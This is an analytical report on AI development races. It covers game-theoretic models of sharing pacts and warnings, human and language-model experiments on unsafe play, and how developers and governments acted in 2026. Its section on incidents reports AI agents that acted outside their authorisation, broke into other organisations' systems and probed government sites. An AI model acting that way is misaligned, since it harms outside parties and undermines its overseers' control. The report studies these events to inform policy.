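The pact works only if each state prefers it to a race, which can depend on how far ahead the leader is. In one example, the leader must be exactly two discoveries ahead. With a gap of one, the laggard would rather try to overtake, and with a gap of three or more, the leader is too confident of winning to share anything. Higher stakes can make the pact more attractive to the leader. In the same example, if losing the race were only a quarter as bad, the leader would prefer to race at any gap because it would have less to fear from the laggard.

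Paying the laggard to stay out of the race may not work as well as sharing discoveries with it. The leader moves further ahead while it pays, and may eventually have no reason to continue. A laggard that foresees this refuses the deal. Sharing discoveries keeps the laggard close enough to threaten to start racing again. Stafford and Trager find that a sharing pact can sometimes survive even if the leader can't detect the laggard's secret research. It can also work in some cases where the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, if the leader shares one on a fixed schedule.

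A shared fear of accidents makes the pact easier for the leader to accept. If the laggard's accidents would be harmful enough, the leader gains by keeping it out of the race no matter how far behind it is. Stafford and Trager give both states the same chance of an accident. Their reasoning suggests that a leader would have more reason to share if it distrusted the laggard's control of AI, but that a laggard would have more reason to refuse if it distrusted the leader's, because the pact guarantees the leader's victory.

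Their historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to states that lacked it. Many of those states objected, including several that American intelligence had judged capable of building a bomb within a decade. The superpowers revised the draft to promise help with civilian nuclear technology, and the UN General Assembly approved it in June 1968.

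The record since then is mixed. Some studies cited by Stafford and Trager find that states receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons, though one of them also finds that joining the treaty makes a weapons programme less likely. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, but this is partly because alliances with nuclear powers have discouraged others from building them.

Gan considers a more radical form of sharing, in which every laboratory immediately publishes all its capability discoveries. Because each discovery then advances every laboratory, none can get ahead, and each bears all the danger that its own research adds. In his model, the laboratories slow to the pace that a common rule would set. Actual open-source releases fall well short of this, since developers publish late and keep some research private.

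### The two messages of a warning

Someone who warns that advanced AI could destroy humanity is claiming both that AI will be extremely powerful and that its builders may fail to control it. The belief that AI is hard to control lowers q, which encourages restraint. But if hearers think AI's power raises the value of the prize more than the harm of a disaster, the belief that AI is powerful can lower v, the value of the status quo, which encourages racing.

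In the build-or-hold game with e = 0.8, the result depends on how much of each message the players accept. The values below are illustrative, and the calculations are this report's own.

| What both players accept | v | q | Both hold | Build while rival holds | Both build | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither message | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.42 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Control message in part | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.24 | Assurance game |
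| Power message in full, control message in part | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.24 | Both prefer the race |
| Both messages in full | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.06 | Assurance game |

After the warning, the players in the third row are much more pessimistic and believe they would probably lose control. They still prefer the race to mutual restraint because they now also see a safe win as four times as far above the status quo as disaster is below it. An agreement to hold can last only if q falls below 0.2.

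The condition for lasting restraint, q < v, is the same as

(1 − q)/q > G/L,

where *G* is the gain from a safe win and *L* the loss from disaster, both measured from the status quo. The left-hand side is the odds of losing control. Before the warning, these odds were 0.43 and the ratio of gain to loss was 1. In the third row, the odds have risen to 1.5 but the ratio has risen to 4. In the last row, the odds are 9 and the ratio is still 4.

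A warning could avoid this problem by stating, as Katzke and Futerman do, that a more powerful system would also cause a worse disaster. If the loss grows as much as the gain, the ratio stays at 1, and a q of 0.4 is low enough for restraint.

One player who hears mainly about power can cancel the effect on the other. Suppose one government is in the third row and its rival is in the second. The third-row government builds regardless of what its rival does. The second-row government would prefer mutual restraint, but it expects the other to build. It therefore builds too, because building gets it 0.24 and holding only 0.08.

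### Which message people take up

Some historical evidence suggests that people can take up a warning's message about power and largely ignore the rest. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* quotes a message about chemical and biological weapons that Ayman al-Zawahiri, later al-Qaeda's leader, sent in April 1999. "We only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them," he wrote, referring to repeated public warnings that such weapons were easy to make. His group started a programme the next month, with a budget of only $2,000 to $4,000. But a terrorist group wants to cause harm, so its reaction is a poor guide to how a government would respond to a danger it shares.

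Eliezer Yudkowsky's influence on AI development is a harder case to interpret. He is now well known for warning that AI will destroy humanity. *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) reports that he also inspired a co-founder of DeepMind and helped connect the company with the investor Peter Thiel. But Yudkowsky at first wanted to speed up the arrival of superintelligence, so his early influence may have come from his enthusiasm as much as from his warnings.

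People who take a warning about control seriously may still go ahead, as the physicists who built the atomic bomb did. In 1942 Edward Teller realised that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. His calculations were flawed, but Stafford and colleagues note that physicists remained worried until the first test in July 1945 and held it anyway. Fear of a German bomb had helped drive the project, yet Germany had surrendered two months before the test. Microbiologists did pause recombinant DNA research in 1974, but they faced nothing like a wartime rival.

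Surveys suggest that newcomers respond to warnings much more than experts do. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) questioned 89 people before and after a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. No self-described experts raised their estimate, and 20 per cent of them lowered it. After the event, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment was 70 per cent. People who choose to attend such an event may be unusually open to its message, and the survey doesn't show whether the change lasted.

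*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a similarly weak effect on AI experts. Their concern rose slightly after they read articles about AI safety, but the data were not strong enough to show that the articles caused the change.

If political leaders resemble newcomers, warnings could change their minds considerably, but leaders also take advice from experts. Neither set of results shows what the people who heard the warnings came to think about the prize, so the results can show a fall in q but not in v. The responses of governments and laboratories to the incidents of 2026 come closer to testing for both.

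## What experiments and the conduct of 2026 show

In a laboratory race, researchers can tell players exactly how dangerous it is to rush, which nobody can do for a government. They can then test whether unsafe choices depend on the size of the danger or on the state of the race. Two 2026 studies did this, one with people and one with language models.

### The game behind the experiments

Both studies use a game from *To regulate or not*. Two developers compete over many rounds. In each round, a developer either pays a small cost to play safe or plays unsafe for free and moves *f* times as fast. The two share the round's income in proportion to their speed, and whoever finishes first also wins a large prize. A developer that always plays unsafe loses everything with probability *p*. If it plays unsafe in half the rounds, the probability is *p*/2.

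In a short race the prize matters far more than the income from each round. Two thresholds then follow.

1. If both developers always play safe, they tie and split the prize. If both always play unsafe, they also tie, but they finish f times as fast and each keeps its share with probability 1 − p. Per round, the unsafe race is worth f(1 − p) times as much as the safe one. Both therefore do better with safety when p > 1 − 1/f.
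2. The game assumes that developers copy whoever is doing well. Suppose a developer is equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe rival. Playing safe earns half a prize against the first and nothing against the second. Playing unsafe earns a whole prize against the first and half against the second, all multiplied by f(1 − p). Safety therefore spreads only when p > 1 − 1/(3f).

With f = 1.5, the thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Below 33 per cent, unsafe play spreads, and this makes the developers better off. Above 78 per cent, safe play spreads without any regulation. In between, both developers would be better off playing safe, but unsafe play still spreads. Belief about the danger matters in this game because it determines which of these situations the developers think they are in.

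In a long race, where income from each round matters more than the prize, developers may instead become more careful than is profitable if customers often find out who is cutting corners. *To regulate or not* recommends encouraging risk in that case, but it measures welfare only by the developers' payoffs.

In the basic game, every developer is equally likely to meet every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* instead uses networks in which a few developers have many rivals and most have few. Unsafe play is rarer in these networks in almost every setting, which suggests that a regulator could achieve a lot by influencing a few well-connected firms.

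### How people played

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* analysed the choices of 338 of the 471 people recruited online. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test of the rules. Participants played in pairs, each as a company in a technology race. A safe choice moved a company forward by 1 step and an unsafe choice by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and nobody knew which round would be the last.

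The company in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2. Each round also paid between 0.6 and 2.4 units, and an unsafe choice paid 1.4 units more than a safe one. But the winner might suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. This risk rose with the winner's share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. The experimenters told players the maximum and showed them their own risk in every round.

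The three groups behaved much more alike than the experimenters' evolutionary model predicts. At its main settings, the model predicts unsafe play about 99, 98 and 2 per cent of the time, but the groups played unsafe 64, 56 and 56 per cent of the time.

The experimenters had planned to compare the groups at 60 and 90 per cent maximum risk, and found no difference. The group at 10 per cent played unsafe more often, by about a third of a standard deviation, a fairly small effect that was only just statistically significant. But they added that group later, and 69 per cent of it was South African, compared with 23 and 43 per cent of the other two. The effect of the maximum risk was no longer significant in an analysis that adjusted for nationality and other characteristics.

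The payoffs may explain why such a large change in risk had so little effect. The table shows expected earnings in units, calculated for this report, alongside what people did.

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Always unsafe against a safe rival | Both always unsafe | One unsafe choice against a safe rival | Unsafe choices by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 109 | 64% |
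| 60% | 59 | 49 | 27 | 102 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 7 | 97 | 56% |

If players had to be always safe or always unsafe, the game would be Deadlock at a 10 per cent risk and an assurance game at 60 or 90 per cent. But players could choose again in every round. Against a rival who always plays safe, a single unsafe choice turns a tie into a win and adds little risk, so it greatly improves the player's expected payoff even at 90 per cent. Teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model face the same temptation to be slightly less careful than their rivals. This temptation disappears only if the rival responds in kind.

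### Risk, rivals and falling behind

Before the race, each person chose one of six coin-flip gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70. The appetite for risk shown by this choice did not predict how often they played unsafe in the race.

That finding concerns people's attitudes to risk, not their beliefs about how large the risk is. A cautious person may still race if they think the danger is small. The experimenters told everyone the true odds, so participants didn't have to form their own beliefs about them and couldn't trust their own safeguards more than a rival's.

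The rival's last move was a better predictor. In one analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had played unsafe as after the rival had played safe. But the experimenters' planned analysis also accounted for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. In that analysis, when a player's own last move had been safe, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high after an unsafe move by the rival, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance. Part of the apparent retaliation may therefore come from pairs in which both players were reckless from the start.

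The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe play is weaker than the title implies. In the simplest analysis, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to play unsafe, though the difference was not statistically significant. The expected pattern appeared in a more detailed analysis, mainly when both players had just played safe. In that situation, each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter (p = 0.048 in one version and 0.11 in another). After a player's own unsafe choice, a larger lead raised those odds. The experimenters did not plan these analyses in advance, and they warn against interpreting them as causal.

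Even where the pattern holds, it need not reflect fear. Only a winner could suffer a setback, so a player with no hope of winning gained 1.4 units from each unsafe choice at no risk. A player sure to win gained the same 1.4 units but, by this report's calculation, gave up about 7 at a maximum risk of 60 per cent. At a maximum risk of 90 per cent, a player whose rival always played unsafe did better to finish a close second than to tie. Playing safe once, and so finishing second, was worth about 17 units, compared with 7 for matching the rival throughout.

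Only winners faced the danger, so a pessimist could avoid it by not trying to win. The level of risk should therefore have mattered more than in a race where everyone shares the danger. The weak response to risk gives some support to the view that competition overrides concern about it. But participants could earn at most £5 on top of a fixed £2, and people may treat losing a few pounds very differently from a catastrophe.

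The experimenters also fitted their evolutionary model to the results. The model reproduces the small differences between the groups only if players hardly respond to how much a strategy earns. In the best fit, a player comparing two strategies would switch to one that earned 50 units more only 62 per cent of the time (this report's calculation), compared with 50 per cent by pure chance. The fit therefore explains little about why people chose as they did.

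### How language models played

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game, each against copies of itself. Over the first five rounds, unsafe play ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56 per cent for people. The models also differed in how they responded to the maximum risk.

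| Player | Risk 10% | Risk 60% | Risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The three Gemini models responded to risk much more than people did, and the two GPT models hardly responded at all. Claude Opus 5 responded most strongly, playing unsafe almost every time when the risk was 10 per cent and almost never when it was 90 per cent.

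An instruction about risk had an even larger effect. When the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very unwilling, unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, average unsafe play stayed between 49 and 62 per cent whichever gamble they had chosen. The models were instructed how to play, so the result doesn't show that they have their own attitudes to risk.

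It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. When Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 per cent. In another test, they replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q and told the story of the race in different ways. The change of story affected play when P meant safe but not when Q did, although the game was identical.

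Races with three to five players show why it is hard to measure the effect of falling behind. When GPT-5-nano was given no description of its executive, it played unsafe 33 per cent of the time when last and 20 per cent when leading. When the executive was described as risk-loving, it played unsafe more often when leading (63 per cent) than when last (50 per cent). Pham and colleagues suggest that this is because unsafe choices are faster, so reckless players tend to become leaders. The same problem affects the human data, where winners had played unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers.

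Language models are poor substitutes for people in this game. Pham and colleagues sorted the players' records into eleven common patterns of play. People showed all eleven, while 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's records fell into three. A model can match the average person's rate of unsafe play without making decisions the way people do.

### Statements and policies before the summer

Real developers face much larger stakes, but their conduct is harder to interpret because several motives can explain the same action. If beliefs about control matter, a developer that can decline to build should slow down when it learns that its systems are harder to control than it thought. If developers act mainly on the prize for winning, it should slow down only when it would lose little of its lead or when someone forces it to.

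In January, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei spoke in favour of a pause if every competitor paused. Their remarks fit both accounts. A developer that fears losing control would want such a pause, but so might one that cares mainly about winning and is already ahead, since the pause would preserve its lead. Such remarks are also easy to make and may improve a company's reputation. If the two men were sincere, their remarks count against Deadlock.

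Anthropic decided in February that it would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The policy closely resembles the public-information race of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows, whatever the teams' shared belief about control. It also fits a company that trusts its own safeguards more than its rivals', and Anthropic defends the policy on those grounds. Commercial pressure could explain it too, because a promise to stop is expensive for a company with customers and investors.

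In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. The statement warns that AI development could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and adds that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories thus expressed both a fear of losing control and a reason to race despite it, as one would expect in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game without trust. But they asked the US government only to support work on the tools for slowing down, and signing didn't commit their employers to anything.

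### The incidents and the pauses

In tests over the summer, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic acted outside their authorisation and broke into other organisations' systems, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Anthropic's disclosure.

Both companies then paused some of their work without waiting for rivals to do the same. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

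These pauses are the best evidence from 2026 that beliefs about control affect conduct, because they followed direct evidence that control had failed. A developer interested only in the prize would be expected to repair the fault and continue. But a short pause does little to reduce a developer's chance of winning. In Gan's model of three equal laboratories, falling two weeks behind both rivals would lower a laboratory's chance only from 33.3 to about 32.6 per cent, by this report's calculation. Even a company that cared mainly about the prize might accept that loss to avoid another incident.

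OpenAI went further in September. After more incidents, it paused training of its most capable models and said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). A pause without an end date could reduce the chance of winning much more. On the same assumptions, a six-month delay would lower it to about 24 per cent.

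However, there were other reasons to stop. The agents had harmed an outside company, which could expose OpenAI to legal claims, and a US senator had already opened an inquiry, according to Axios's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). These consequences fall on the company responsible, so the pauses could show that developers respond to risks to themselves without showing that they would respond to a shared risk.

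### The call to pace development

In September, Amodei called for developers to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Hassabis, Elon Musk and Sam Altman soon expressed support.

Amodei calls for a slower race, but his second essay on the subject suggests he thinks AI can be controlled. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as arguing that the risks depend heavily on what builders and societies choose to do, and that with the right choices "we can make them very small". In the notation used here, Amodei thinks q is close to 1 but worries that competition lowers s, so he can want a slower race without wanting to give up building. thezvi considers even Anthropic's best practices woefully inadequate, which gives him a different reason to want a slowdown. The two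 could support the same limit on the pace of development and still disagree about whether anyone should eventually build superintelligence.

Amodei also describes how reputation can make precautions profitable. He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He writes that those companies take more interest in a practice after a few people have mentioned it. thezvi points out that applicants may praise a practice just to fit in. If Amodei is right, a company could adopt safety measures to win staff and customers, whatever it believed about losing control of AI.

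The prize could also explain the call. Critics mentioned in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* warn that government intervention could protect established companies from competition. A slowdown might also preserve the American lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow America's path closely. Chinese developers learn from American models, so a delay in releasing new ones would slow them too. Limits on computing power would reduce the American lead, but probably not eliminate it. An American company that cared only about staying ahead of China could therefore accept a slowdown more easily than race models with a fixed penalty for delay imply.

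The Chinese reaction fits this suspicion. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, published on 14 September, reports that China called the idea a "Cold War tactic". In Roussel and colleagues' model, too, the laggard has more reason than the frontrunner to reject a pause. A government can object to being kept in second place even if it is not confident that it can control superintelligence, so the reaction is weak evidence of what China believes about the danger.

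By November, people were discussing what a limit might measure. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026), citing TechCrunch, describes Pachocki's proposal to base a limit on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Developers would agree not to pass a chosen score until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. This resembles the pacing profile of Fudenberg and Koh, in which firms wait at a threshold for safety to catch up. But Pachocki did not name a first limit, and no company was bound by one. He also conceded that better reasoning techniques can make a model more capable without changing its score, so a developer could keep to the limit and still get ahead of its rivals.

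A developer that feared losing control would have a reason to propose such a limit, while one that wanted only the prize would prefer a limit that its rivals reached first or that it could evade. Observers can't tell the two apart from the proposal until somebody sets a number and a company has to stop. Companies may also have legal reasons to speak openly about danger. Under30CEO notes that Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing mentioned possible catastrophic outcomes, and companies that sell shares generally have to disclose serious risks.

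### What governments agreed

Governments took smaller steps. The companies that signed the White House Accord agreed to controls and audits but not to a limit on speed, roughly as a prize-driven model predicts. A government that thought even careful builders would probably lose control of their AI should have wanted a limit too, but one that shared Amodei's confidence in good practice might have thought controls were enough. The companies may have hoped that a voluntary accord would make binding laws less likely.

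The United States and China also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold talks on superintelligence, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). States in an assurance game would start this way, because each needs to learn whether the other is also willing to hold back. But two states determined to win would also want to prevent an accident from being mistaken for an attack, and both kinds of state risk very little by talking. Inspections of data centres would be much stronger evidence of a willingness to stop, because each side would have to reveal something its rival could use.

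### How large people think the risk is

Surveys measure beliefs directly, but most available figures predate the incidents of 2026. Roussel and colleagues report that experts' median estimates of the chance of human extinction are often around 5 per cent. An earlier survey estimated a 31 per cent chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome, a much broader category than loss of control. In a 2023 YouGov poll of the public, 43 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction, and about 60 per cent supported a six-month pause. Such a poll does not measure how likely people think a disaster is.

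Even a precise estimate of the overall risk would not give the separate values of q and s used in the race models. The overall risk is 1 − qs, where q is the chance that full precautions work and s is the share of precautions that builders take. Someone who puts the risk at 31 per cent may believe that q is 0.69 and that builders will take every precaution. They then have reason to support an agreement not to build, as long as the status quo is worth more than 0.69. Or they may believe that full precautions always work (q = 1) but that competition will remove 31 per cent of them, in which case they have reason to support an agreement to build carefully.

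As with the earlier 10 per cent risk, whether these estimates justify restraint also depends on how bad a disaster would be. If 5 per cent is the risk that remains after every precaution, a mutual hold can last only if a disaster would be more than 19 times as bad as a safe win is good. At 31 per cent, the threshold falls to about 2.2 times. The surveys didn't include that comparison.
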